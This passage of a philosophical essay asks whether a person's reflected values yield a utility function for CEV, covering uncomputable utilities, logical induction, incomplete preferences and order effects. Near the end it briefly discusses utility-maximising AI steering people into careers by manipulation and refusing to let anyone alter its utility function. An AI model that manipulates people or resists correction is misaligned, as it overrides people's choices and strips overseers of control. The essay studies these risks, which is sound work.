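These numbers satisfy the averaging formula. At the start there is a 1/4 chance that Ann pushes the button on day 1, which is worth 10, and a 3/4 chance that she doesn't, which leaves Fred's expected utility at −3.33. The average is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, his original expected utility. He can keep updating indefinitely without ever having to check whether an endless string of zeros contains a 1.

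If Fred controlled the button himself, he would push it at once. Demski uses the example only to show how to update a discontinuous preference coherently, not to solve the problem of procrastination.

### A button connected to a random program

The calculation was easy because we gave Fred the probability that Ann never pushes the button. In her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy describes a case in which no program can work out that probability.

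A machine tosses a fair coin repeatedly and reads the results as the text of a program. The programming language is prefix-free, meaning no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so the machine can detect where the program ends. The machine then runs the program and pushes the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. If the program never halts, or the tosses never form a complete program, the machine never pushes the button.

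The process is computable. Suppose reading each bit takes at least one step. We can then find the probability of a push on day 20 by going through all 2²⁰ (about a million) sequences of twenty tosses and counting those that make the machine halt on step 20. The same method gives the exact probability of any finite record of days.

But the probability that the machine ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program halts. This number is called Chaitin's constant, after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, and is usually written Ω. Each program of k bits has probability 2⁻ᵏ of being chosen, so Ω is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all programs that halt.

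No program can compute Ω to whatever accuracy we choose. Suppose one could, and we used it to find a number q such that Ω lies between q and q + 1/1,024. We could then run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and add up the probabilities of those that halt. Once the total passed q, no program of ten bits or fewer that was still running could ever halt, because it would add at least 1/1,024 and take the total above Ω. We would then know which programs of ten bits or fewer halt. The same method would work for any length, so it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

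Fred's expected utility at the start is 20Ω − 10, so no program can compute it either. Waiting some days without seeing a push doesn't change this. If Ωₙ is the probability of a push in the first n days, then after n days without one, the chance of a later push is (Ω − Ωₙ) / (1 − Ωₙ). A program can calculate Ωₙ, so if it could also calculate this chance, it could calculate Ω.

This can affect a real choice. Suppose Fred can replace the machine with a device that has a known probability r of pushing the button. If Ω is greater than r, he can eventually discover this by running programs until enough of them have halted. If Ω is less than r, he should accept the device, but there is no general method he can use to find this out.

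Kosoy asks how often a utility function is uncomputable while all the relevant expectations are computable. Her example shows that replacing histories with propositions doesn't remove the problem, though it doesn't show that this combination is rare. If Fred insists on exact expectations, he may be unable to calculate them even when he knows exactly how the world works.

### Logical induction

Demski answers that Fred should not insist on exact expectations. Fred's uncertainty about Ω is mathematical, and he can reduce it by thinking, without observing anything new. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this, since it requires him to be certain of every logical consequence of what he knows.

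*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as a slow process of deduction produces new theorems. The paper compares the probabilities to market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. The program is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

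For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader can buy one share a day, and once someone proves the statement, every share is worth a dollar. The trader then gains 50 cents a day without limit, so a logical inductor would not set these prices.

Similar arguments yield several guarantees. The probability of every statement converges, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 per cent, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying low and selling high. The final probabilities obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can check them. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. For each new input, the inductor eventually gives a high probability to the output being one of these numbers, long before it could run the program on that input. If it can't predict the distant digits of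 π, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent.

In Demski's proposal, a logical inductor's expectations replace the utility function. We define a quantity, such as "10 if someone ever pushes the button, and −10 otherwise", and the inductor estimates it as it would any other unknown number, so we don't need a program that computes the quantity from a history.

Most of the guarantees concern only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor would still be one if we set every price on day 23 to 0 and left the other days' prices unchanged. They describe their program as theoretically interesting but impractical.

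Even in the long run, a logical inductor can be wrong about whether programs halt. Suppose a program M never halts, but the axioms of arithmetic can't prove this. The inductor's probability that M halts then approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1. If it approached 0, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, spending less than a dollar in total. The axioms can't rule out that every share will pay a dollar, and the criterion counts such possible profits.

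A logical inductor can therefore give Fred an estimate of Ω every day, and the estimates will converge, but not to Ω. If the axioms prove nothing false, the inductor becomes certain in the limit about every program that halts, but it also assigns some probability of halting to programs like M, which never halt. The limit of its estimates is therefore too high, and so is its estimate of Fred's expected utility. Kosoy remained unconvinced that logical induction could solve such problems, and these guarantees do not show that it can.

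### An agent that waits forever

Demski admits that an agent of this kind could procrastinate forever if it had a real reason to wait. For example, suppose Fred now controls the button. He gets 15 if he pushes it after M has halted, 10 if he pushes it sooner, and −10 if he never pushes it. M never halts, but Fred can't prove this, and his probability that it halts settles at 90 per cent. Waiting for M is then worth 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 10 = 12.5, more than the 10 he would get for pushing now. He makes the same calculation every day, never pushes the button and ends up with −10.

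Fred might learn not to expect M to halt for a very long time, but he can still coherently believe that it will halt eventually. Demski compares this to believing in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number but consistent with the axioms of arithmetic. M halting after a nonstandard number of steps is also consistent with those axioms, although Fred could wait forever without seeing it happen.

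Demski thinks people might strongly object if a system they had built behaved like this, and that this would count as a failure of alignment. He leaves open how they could give the system feedback that prevents the mistake. CEV might have an advantage here, since a Fred who had reflected further might see the danger and want the AI to push the button by some fixed date. But choosing the date would be a matter of judgement, because M might be about to halt.

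### Is there still a utility function?

Desirabilities don't presuppose a utility function, but we can often construct one from them. Suppose the propositions are about endless histories, and Fred's probabilities and values are countably additive. This means that if a proposition divides into an endless list of cases that exclude each other, its probability is the sum of theirs, and so is its value. Suppose also that the value of every proposition is finite, and is zero if its probability is zero. The Radon–Nikodym theorem, a standard result about quantities that add up in this way, then guarantees that there is a function u on histories such that

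value(A) = ∫ u dP, taken over the histories in which A is true.

The desirability of A is therefore the probability-weighted average of u over those histories. Bolker takes u to be the utility function in Jeffrey's theory.

We can find u for a history by following the desirability of longer and longer beginnings of it. With probability 1, these desirabilities approach the history's utility. In the example with Ann, if she never pushes the button, they are 0 before the first day, −3.33 after one day and −7.78 after three, and they approach −10. If she pushes it, the desirability jumps to 10 and stays there. These limits give exactly the utility function that no program can compute, although Fred can calculate every desirability in the sequence. Demski later made the similar point that an uncomputable utility function seems less strange if it only summarises a coherent set of expectations.

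We can define a function on complete stories even if every proposition divides further, as Bolker assumes. We can list all the yes-or-no questions that Fred could ever consider and treat each consistent set of answers as a complete story, although no story is itself one of his propositions. The stories use his own vocabulary of friends, boats and villages, so we don't need to identify these things among particles.

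The recovered function is weaker than the V of the CEV hypothesis, which is supposed to rank every lottery over histories, including one that gives a particular history for certain. If Fred's island has a fair coin toss every day forever, each complete history has a probability of 0. We could then change the utility of any one history, or of a million, without changing the desirability of any proposition, so Fred's desirabilities may not determine which of two such histories is better. The recovered function also depends on which probabilities we use, so the two descriptions of Fred's attitude to storms lead to different functions.

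The method requires countable additivity. Suppose Fred is certain that Ann will push the button some day, but gives each particular day a probability of 0. This violates countable additivity, because the days' probabilities add up to 0 while the probability that she ever pushes it is 1. However many days pass without a push, Fred is still certain that one will come, so the desirability stays at 10. The method, which values a history by following the desirability of its longer and longer beginnings, would then assign a utility of 10 to the history in which she never pushes the button.

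A logical inductor can make a similar mistake. On any given day its probabilities may be inconsistent, so they may not correspond to any utility function. Its final probabilities are consistent, but they cover every story that the axioms can't rule out, which can include one where someone eventually pushes the button, though not on day 1, day 2 or any other ordinary day. Suppose that however many days pass without a push, the inductor stays 90 per cent confident that one will eventually happen. It then values an endless run of such days at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, although its true utility is −10.

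Valuing propositions instead of complete histories therefore doesn't refute the CEV hypothesis. If Fred's desirabilities become coherent and countably additive, some utility function represents them. But the AI doesn't have to compute this function or take a complete physical history as its input.

### What CEV would produce

On this view, CEV would output a way to answer questions about Fred's values instead of a formula that scores histories. Given a proposition such as "the village builds a harbour", the AI would estimate how desirable Fred would find it after further reflection. To choose between a harbour and a school, it would compare its estimates for the two plans. It would revise the estimates as it learned more about the island and worked out more of Fred's reasoning.

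The AI could act before Fred's reflection is finished. Suppose it gives the harbour a desirability of 4, and the school a desirability of 3 or 7 with equal probability, depending on an argument whose outcome it hasn't worked out. The school's present desirability is 5, so if the AI has to decide now, it should prefer the school. If the AI could predict that further thought would raise this number, it should raise the number now. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs in roughly this way.

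The AI would also need to keep Fred's probabilities separate from his desirabilities, so that it could correct his beliefs about storms without changing how much he minds them. And Fred's reflection would have to behave enough like logical induction for the estimates to settle. The market argument, like the money pumps, sets a standard but doesn't show that a person who thinks for long enough will meet it. Jeffrey's axioms also require complete preferences, so they don't help if Fred can't rank some propositions.

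## Preferences that stay incomplete or depend on the path of reflection

Fred might be unable to rank some options however long he reflects, even if every history were finite and easy for a program to read. Or he might end up with a complete ranking that depends on which arguments he heard first. In either case, his reflection would not lead to a single function V.

### A gap that a bonus does not close

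Suppose Fred is choosing between becoming a navigator (A) and becoming the village healer (B), and after long reflection he prefers neither. We can test whether he finds them equally good by adding a third option, A-plus, which is the same life as a navigator but with a slightly better boat. If he found A and B equally good, he would prefer A-plus to B. If he prefers A-plus to A but still has no preference between A-plus and B, he has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and his preferences are incomplete.

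If we forced Fred to choose, he might toss a coin. That wouldn't show that he finds the careers equally good, because he would be just as willing to toss it if one of them came with the boat.

Fred does not contradict himself, so this pattern isn't what Yudkowsky calls muddle. He would contradict himself only if his ranking were complete. In that case, having no preference between B and either A or A-plus would mean that both were exactly as good as B, and so as good as each other, yet he prefers A-plus to A. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) similarly suggest in *Small amendment arguments* that all cases of this kind threaten rational choice only if the underlying ranking is complete.

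A gap also shows up when we try to measure Fred's utilities. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) recounts an example by the economist Robert Aumann. Someone prefers cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the gamble if coffee is unlikely, but there is no exact probability at which the preference changes. Similarly, Fred might prefer a gamble between the best and worst histories to life as a navigator if the chance of the best is above 60 per cent, and the reverse if it is below 40 per cent. In between he has no answer, so our calibration gives a range instead of a number.

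Fred might also have an exact ranking that he hasn't discovered yet. CEV could help him discover it, because an AI could tell him what a healer's days are like. Only a gap in his ranking that remained after he knew everything relevant would count against the CEV hypothesis.

### Trading down

The usual argument against gaps in preferences is another money pump. Fred has A-plus, and someone offers him B for it. He has no preference between them, so he may accept. The same person then offers him A in exchange for B, and again he may accept. He has traded A-plus for A, which he likes less, even though he knew about both offers from the start.

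But Fred's preferences don't require him to accept both offers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wants to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that accept being switched off, suggests a policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down, which prevents the loss. After trading A-plus for B, Fred would refuse to trade B for A.

This policy never makes Fred act against a preference, provided that his strict preferences are transitive and he knows which offers are coming. Suppose he has turned down Z and must now choose between X and Y. The policy rules out X because X is worse than Z, so he takes Y. This would go against his preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than Z, and Fred would have foreseen this and kept Z.

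Sami Petersen proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, an agent considers whole plans and, among those it now finds acceptable, picks one that was not previously worse than any of the others. Such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome. Its preferences don't have to be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better.

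### Does the past count?

Gustafsson's case for completeness depends on decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still open should matter. Suppose Fred and his twin both work as healers and are both offered A. Fred once had A-plus, but his twin never did. They have the same preferences and options, but Thornley's policy allows the twin to accept A and forbids Fred from accepting it. This difference is hard to justify if only the options still open matter.

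The two offers differ if "A after giving up A-plus" counts as a different outcome from plain A. Gustafsson allows such distinctions only where a rational person may care about the difference. In an example he takes from Broome, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to climbing mountains, but prefers climbing mountains to staying at home, because refusing the mountains would be cowardly. This person may rationally care about cowardice, so staying at home when the alternative is the mountains counts as a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative is Rome. It is less clear that Fred may rationally care about a boat he once gave up.

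He may not need to. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley describes someone who can't compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari and has to make a series of choices. Bradley concludes that this person can still be rational over time, and that the relation between preference and permission is subtler than philosophers usually assume. Fred can say he has no preference between A and B, but this alone doesn't make it reasonable to take A.

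Gustafsson also needs a sequence of offers that forces a loss, which the career trades do not. He assumes that preferences that force a person to be irrational in one possible situation are irrational everywhere, since rationality should not depend on luck. He therefore constructs another money pump using a rule of caution, under which Fred should avoid any situation where he might permissibly end up worse off and could not end up better off. Fred can answer that he controls what he will do in that situation. This answer works only if he may consider what he gave up earlier, so the dispute again depends on separability.

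The publisher's page for *Money-Pump Arguments* nevertheless describes the argument for completeness as compelling, like those for transitivity and independence. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, but his argument against strictly circular preferences does not. This is some reason to expect reflection to remove circles more reliably than gaps. Someone who trades in a circle has to give something up to stop losing money, while Fred only has to remember A-plus. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, a later paper by Petersen takes up Aumann's claim that the completeness axiom is neither descriptively accurate nor normatively compelling.

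Critics also worry that Thornley's policy would gradually complete Fred's preferences. After giving up A-plus for B, he refuses A, just as he would if he preferred B. Over many choices, an observer might come to describe him with a single utility function. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it picked the direction arbitrarily. He also proves that some sets of options stay unranked however many choices an agent faces, even when it keeps meeting options it had never thought of.

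One can object that the arbitrary pick at the start then completes the preferences all at once, but for CEV the difference between a pick and a preference matters. If Fred happened to choose the sea and an AI fitted a utility function to him, the function would rank navigating above healing, although he never thought navigating was better.

### Several functions in place of one

In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that doesn't assume completeness. If Fred's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, some set of utility functions represents them. He finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If its expected utility is higher under one function and lower under another, his preferences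 don't rank the two lotteries.

Two functions are enough for the career example. Both give 0 to the worst history and 10 to the best.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A: navigator | 6 | 4 |
| A-plus: navigator with a better boat | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| B: healer | 4 | 6 |
| Fair coin toss between A and B | 5 | 5 |
| C: ferryman | 4.8 | 4.8 |

A-plus scores higher than A on both functions, so Fred prefers it. B scores lower than A and A-plus on the first function and higher than them on the second, so he can't rank it against either.

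The idea behind the theorem is geometric. Exchanging one lottery for another moves some probability between histories. By independence, whether Fred welcomes such a move doesn't depend on which lottery he starts from. By transitivity, two welcome moves in a row make a welcome move. With continuity, the welcome moves form a closed cone in a space that has one dimension for each history. Every closed cone of this kind is the overlap of half-spaces, regions that lie on one side of a flat boundary, and each half-space consists of the moves that don't lower the average of one function. If Fred's preferences are complete, the cone is itself a half-space, so a single utility function represents them.

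More than one set can represent the same preferences. We could add the average of the two functions in the table without changing the preferences, because any option that does better on both functions also does better on their average. We could also multiply one function by a thousand without changing the preferences, so this representation doesn't need the common scale that averaging the functions would need. Petersen relies on a related theorem by Richard Bradley, in which each member of the set pairs a desirability function with its own probabilities.

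The last two rows of the table show that, strangely, Fred must prefer the coin toss to C even though he can't rank C against either of its possible results, A and B. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes an axiom that forbids this. The axiom lets you prefer one lottery to another only if you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a wide enough range of options. If Fred accepted the axiom on reflection and kept such gaps, even a set of utility functions could not represent his preferences.

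In a second puzzle, a coin toss has determined which of two sealed letters offers Fred A and which offers him B. Someone then adds a small bonus to the first letter. If the bonus is worth 0.5 with either career, the first letter is worth 5.5 on both functions and the second is worth 5, so Fred should take the first. Yet however the coin landed, he has no preference between the contents of the two letters. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that he should still take the first letter, because it has the same odds as the second but better possible outcomes. They reject the rival principle that he may choose any gamble that is certain not to leave him with an outcome he likes less. Their conclusion agrees with the set of functions, but Lederman's axiom counts against it.

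### The order of the arguments

Even if Fred always ends up with a complete ranking, the CEV hypothesis still requires every suitable course of reflection to lead him to the same one.

Here is a simple example of how that could fail. Fred starts with 50 points of concern for adventure and 50 for caring for others, and he is going to read a sailor's memoir and a healer's memoir. Each book moves 20 points to its own side if that side has at least 40 points when he opens it. If it has fewer, he reads the book looking for faults and doesn't change. If he reads the sailor's memoir first, adventure rises to 70, caring falls to 30, and the healer's memoir doesn't change him. If he reads the healer's memoir first, he ends with 30 points for adventure and 70 for caring. Both Freds have read both books, and each can explain what was wrong with the one that didn't change him. Rereading the books would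 push the two Freds further apart.

The order in which someone receives evidence about facts need not matter. If one observation doubles the odds of a storm and an independent one cuts them to a third, the odds end up at two thirds of what they were, whichever came first. The order of the memoirs matters because the first one changes how Fred judges the second. If reflecting on values is more like acquiring a taste than collecting evidence about something already settled, order effects are one cause of what Yudkowsky calls spread.

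### Advisors who know everything

Full information might seem to solve the problem, since every Fred would eventually know the same things. Philosophers have long used this idea to define what is good for a person. Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, in a 2013 article comparing such theories with CEV, trace it back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. They also explain why later versions treat the informed self as an advisor. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person already knows and so doesn't want to. Several philosophers therefore define a person's good as what their informed self would want for them as they are now.

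Loeb (1995) attributes the appeal of these theories to the intuitions that a person's good must have some connection to what motivates them and that informed motives are better than uninformed ones. Rosati (1995) describes the theories as trying to lift us from our limited perspectives to a bird's-eye view, from which we could compare lives that seem incomparable to us now. If the theories succeeded, Fred's advisor could rank the navigator's life against the healer's.

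In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable because you can judge some lives only by living them, and living one can leave you unable to experience another as it really is. Suppose the advisor sails round the world and then tries out the life of a healer who has never left the island. He can't share her contentment, because he knows what the rest of the world is like.

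The advisor could instead forget each life before he starts the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a quiet life after living a thousand others may be nothing like living it, so he could still judge it unfairly. Sobel adds that the procedure might drive the advisor mad, or that he might find Fred's ordinary life so poor that he thought Fred would be better off dead. There is also more than one advisor, and Fred's informed self at thirty may disagree with his informed self at sixty. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations these theories remove help shape our capacity to value things as we do.

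Norlin (1995) sets out two further objections by Rosati in a review. First, the advisor needs emotional capacities that the real person may lack. To understand how a blunt man hurts his friends, his advisor must feel for them, but if the man lacks empathy, the advisor's wishes may leave him unmoved. Second, an advisor who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would have to be so changeable that he would have no personality of his own on which to base a preference for either.

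Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also thinks her arguments don't affect theories that give people only the information they can take in. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong summary of the debate, finds a similar weakness in Sobel's case. In its reconstruction, the argument assumes that the advisor must never make a mistake, but people compare ice-cream flavours without meeting that standard.

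This reply helps CEV more than it helps the philosophers. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that a theory of what a person's good consists in has to be right in every case, whereas an AI only needs a reliable enough way of finding out what that good is. They suggest simulating versions of Fred from different starting times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament, so that no version has to live every life or lose its memory. But someone still has to decide which versions take part. If most paths ended in madness, most members chosen at random would be mad.

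Yudkowsky commented on the article that any rational agent needs a coherent utility function, which goes further than his 2004 document. This claim is too strong if Thornley and Petersen are right about gaps. He added that getting a utility function out of an accurate model of messy human decisions takes more than supplying knowledge or running the model forward. In effect, he was admitting that something other than Fred's reflection would have to help determine V.

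### When the end points disagree

A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that if some of a person's informed selves recommend life A and others recommend life B, the two lives may be incomparable for that person. In that case, a theory of well-being should not rank them.

On this view, we can treat the end points of different paths as a set of utility functions. Suppose the Fred who read the sailor first ends up with the first function in the table, and the Fred who read the healer first ends up with the second. Each has a complete ranking and thinks the other is mistaken about careers. Before he opens either book, Fred can conclude that A-plus is better than A and that the coin toss is better than life as a ferryman, because he would think so at both end points. But he doesn't have a ranking of A against B.

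A single strange end point can undermine this rule. If all but one of a million paths lead Fred to value friendship, and on the other a flatterer turns him into a recluse, the functions no longer all favour keeping his friends. We could require only 99 per cent of the end points to agree, but this can bring back circular preferences. With 100 careers and 100 end points, the first end point might rank the careers 1, 2, 3, …, 100, the second 2, 3, …, 100, 1, and so on. Of the 100 end points, 99 prefer career 1 to career 2, 99 prefer career 2 to career 3, and so on, but 99 also prefer career 100 to career 1. Any threshold short of unanimity can produce such a cycle if there are enough options.

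The end points may also differ most on the questions an AI most needs answered. The forum post *CEV* observes that a Marxist and a libertarian can behave much alike in everyday life but would design utterly different universes. The post compares different people, but two future Freds could differ in the same way, agreeing about feeding the hungry and keeping promises but disagreeing about what to do with a galaxy. A commenter replied that this exaggerates the problem, because extrapolation should be based on how people would respond to concrete situations they actually lived in, where abstract ideology matters less.

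### Fred's own standards

Fred can also reject some of the paths. He doesn't want exhaustion, drugs or flattery to decide what he values, and under Yudkowsky's definition, people's volitions should be extrapolated as they wish. Beaulieu makes a related point in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replying to Rosati's objection that full-information theories identify a person with that person's current motives, and so can't properly deal with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are among those motives. If so, Fred's ideals can guide his reflection from the start.

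*Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who uses the example of a watch to ask why it should matter whether reflection is calm or well informed. We keep a watch's battery charged because we want the watch to match the real time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to charge it. Likewise, if Fred's final values are correct only because his reflection produced them, we can't say that one process of reflection is better than another because it tracks the truth better.

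Part of the answer is that Fred already cares about things he can be wrong about. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. More information would correct her on almost any path of reflection, since she presumably wants a happy marriage. The other part is that Fred may simply not want tiredness to shape his values, just as he may not want to lie even when nobody would find out.

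His standards would narrow the paths but may still leave more than one. He might want to keep an open mind and stay loyal to the people who raised him. If these wishes conflict, he needs a further standard to decide between them, and the standard he adopts could depend on what he has just been reading.

Fred's approval at the end of a path doesn't show that the path was a good one either, since a recruit to a sect will usually praise the process that converted him. We could ask Fred for approval at every small step instead, but he could approve each step and still reject the whole change. Suppose he trusts versions of himself whose concern for adventure is within 5 points of his own, and no others. He will approve 40 steps of one point each, which take him from 50 to 90, but the Fred who started at 50 would not have trusted the one at 90.

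### What would count as evidence of convergence

The fact that one person's values settle down is little evidence that they had to settle where they did. Suppose Fred has a bag containing one white pebble, for the sea, and one black pebble, for the village. Each year he draws a pebble, spends the year on that pursuit, and puts the pebble back with another of the same colour, because he has grown fonder of what he did. The share of white pebbles is certain to settle down, but its final value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first pebble he draws is white, there is a 75 per cent chance that white will have the larger share in the long run. After a thousand years Fred's values would look stable, and nothing about him would show that they could have settled somewhere else.

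Comparing several runs from the same starting point would be more informative. Nobody can copy Fred, but researchers could randomly assign similar people to hear the same arguments in different orders, and question them repeatedly. If the groups differed by 40 points at first, by 10 after a month and by 2 after a year, the order would seem not to matter much in the end. A difference that stayed near 40 would be evidence of separate end points, especially if it persisted after each group had heard the other's best reasons. The groups would have to stay apart between sessions because, as one commenter on *CEV* noted, social life makes people's behaviour converge much faster than their values.

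Such a study could also look for gaps by measuring the range of gambles that a person can't rank against a career, and repeating the measurement as the person learned more. If the range shrank from 40–60 per cent to 49–51 per cent, the person probably had a nearly exact ranking all along and didn't know it. If it stopped shrinking while they were still learning, the gap would look real. No study could run for the thousands of years that CEV allows, so applying even a clear result to CEV would require a long extrapolation.

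## What an AI could aim at if there is no such function

Suppose no utility function represents Fred's values, however long he reflects. He still has values, such as wanting his daughter to be safe and preferring fishing to drowning, and an AI could help him with both.

An AI that carried out CEV would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. If they seemed to cohere nowhere, not even in the wish to avoid being killed, then according to Arbital the designers would probably have chosen a silly way to extrapolate them. But the designers couldn't safely keep trying new definitions until one seemed to work, because after a dozen failures, that one would probably have flaws they hadn't noticed.

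### A coherent AI and an incoherent Fred

Two commenters on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* suggest that superintelligent AI systems might have utility functions even if people don't. One of them worries that CEV might be impossible if it has to preserve a person's identity. If we could give Fred a utility function only by removing the conflicts that make him Fred, the function would belong to somebody else.

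An AI that maximises utility also has to rank options that Fred can't rank. He may have no preference between becoming a navigator and becoming a healer, but if the AI's function puts the navigator slightly higher, the AI has a reason to steer him towards becoming one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which AI systems manipulate people into careers that the systems' programming treats as best. Fred might not be able to correct the mistake later because, as Yudkowsky noted in 2004, a self-modifying AI that maximises a fixed utility function won't let anyone tamper with it.

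Advanced AI may not maximise utility. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out a simple argument that it will behave as if it does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite his view that such behaviour can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. They also cite a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, agents can't tractably compute choices that obey the axioms. If an AI need not maximise utility, its designers may be free to give it another aim that suits a person without a utility function.

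### Approximating the function

Fred's values might have a utility function that no program can compute, as his preference about the button does. An engineer could then look for a computable function that approximates it, but in the button case every computable function is badly wrong about some history.

The reason is that computable functions on endless strings of bits are continuous. If a continuous function assigns the all-zero history 0 or more, it is wrong by at least 10. If it assigns less than 0, it also assigns less than 0 to every history that begins with enough zeros. Fred eventually pushes the button in some of those histories, where the function is wrong by more than 10.

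A function that gives 0 to every history ignores the button and is off by exactly 10 each time. So no continuous approximation has a smaller worst-case error than this one.

Normally, a good approximation limits how much an AI can lose by relying on it. If the approximation is never wrong by more than e, the AI can lose at most 2e, because it may overrate the option it picks by e and underrate the best one by e. For the button, e is at least 10, so the limit is at least 20. That is the whole difference between pushing the button and never pushing it, so the limit doesn't rule out losing all of it.

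But the worst case may be very unlikely. A function that gives 10 if someone pushes the button within N days, and −10 otherwise, is wrong only if the first push comes after day N. When Ann controlled the button, the chance of a first push after day 10 was 1/2,048. With a ten-day deadline, the average error is therefore 20/2,048, or about 0.01, and a later deadline would make it smaller.

Somebody has to choose the deadline, though. If a machine running a random program controls the button, a late enough deadline makes the average error as small as we like. But no program can find such a deadline for every margin of error. A program that could do so could also calculate Chaitin's constant, which is uncomputable, by working out the chance of a push before each deadline.

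A deadline can also lead to a bad choice when the options differ in what happens after it. Suppose the deadline is day 1,000. One plan has a 60 per cent chance of pushing the button before then, but destroys the button if it fails. Another is certain to push the button on day 1,001. Fred's utilities for the plans are 2 and 10, but the approximation gives them 2 and −10, so the AI would choose the first plan even though Fred prefers the second.

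If Fred has a gap in his preferences, there is no exact utility function to approximate, and any function we chose would rank some options that he can't.

### Acting where every end point agrees

Suppose Fred gets enough timber each spring for one summer's work, and his AI decides how to use it. The AI could mend his boat or build a harbour in one summer, or it could build an ocean-going ship or a clinic over two. Fred's reflection will leave him with the values of a sailor or those of a healer, depending on which memoir he reads first.

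He now values adventure and caring for others, but he also hates Steve, who would use the harbour too. Neither the sailor nor the healer would still hate Steve. The table shows how good each finished project would be by each of these standards, compared with leaving the timber to rot.

| Project | Fred as a sailor | Fred as a healer | Adventure (now) | Caring (now) | Hatred of Steve (now) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
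| Mended boat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harbour | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Ship | 9 | −3 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Clinic | −3 | 9 | −2 | 5 | 0 |

If the AI keeps options open where the end points disagree, as Yudkowsky recommends, it will build the harbour. Both future Freds prefer a harbour to a mended boat or rotting timber, and building it leaves the ship and the clinic possible later.

If a person's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way instead of guessing.

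The result of this approach depends on what would happen if the AI did nothing. Suppose Fred has already promised his timber to shipwrights, who will build the ship unless the AI stops them. The sailor would now object to any change, so the AI would let them continue, even though the healer would rather see the timber rot. Fred's values and the available projects are the same as before, but the different default leads the AI to a different result.

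Doing nothing is also not always a fair default. A commenter on Arbital imagines becoming dictator of the world and trying not to be a jerk about it. They could divide all resources equally or leave everything as it is, but people could justifiably object to either.

Waiting can also remove options. If the AI waits until Fred is seventy for him to choose between two careers, he may be too old for either.

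The default matters even more if the end points bargain with one another. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a danger in one version, in which a randomly chosen member takes control if the members can't agree. For example, there might be a hundred future Freds. If any of the first ninety-nine took control, the result would be worth 1 to each of those ninety-nine. The last is cruel and would create a world worth −100 to each of the others.

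Failing to agree is therefore worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of the ninety-nine, so they would do better to give the cruel Fred everything, as long as he left them with a world worth 0. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a default.

### Asking again for each decision

The AI could instead ask, before each decision, what Fred would want after careful thought. Oleg Trott's 2024 post *Alignment* suggests giving a very good language model the goal of doing what a certain person would have wanted it to do after considering the matter carefully for a while. He means the person as they were before superintelligence, because he thinks the difficulties of alignment come from trying to control something that can manipulate you.

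This precaution matters because people form many of their preferences through their dealings with others. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, we can't distinguish an AI that respects them from one that has changed what they want.

Asking again each time also lets the AI take account of new facts. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that the usual ways of training language models on human preferences fix those preferences when developers collect the data. The users and the world keep changing after that. The AI also only has to compare the plans it is considering, so it could use estimates of their desirability and would not need a function on complete histories.

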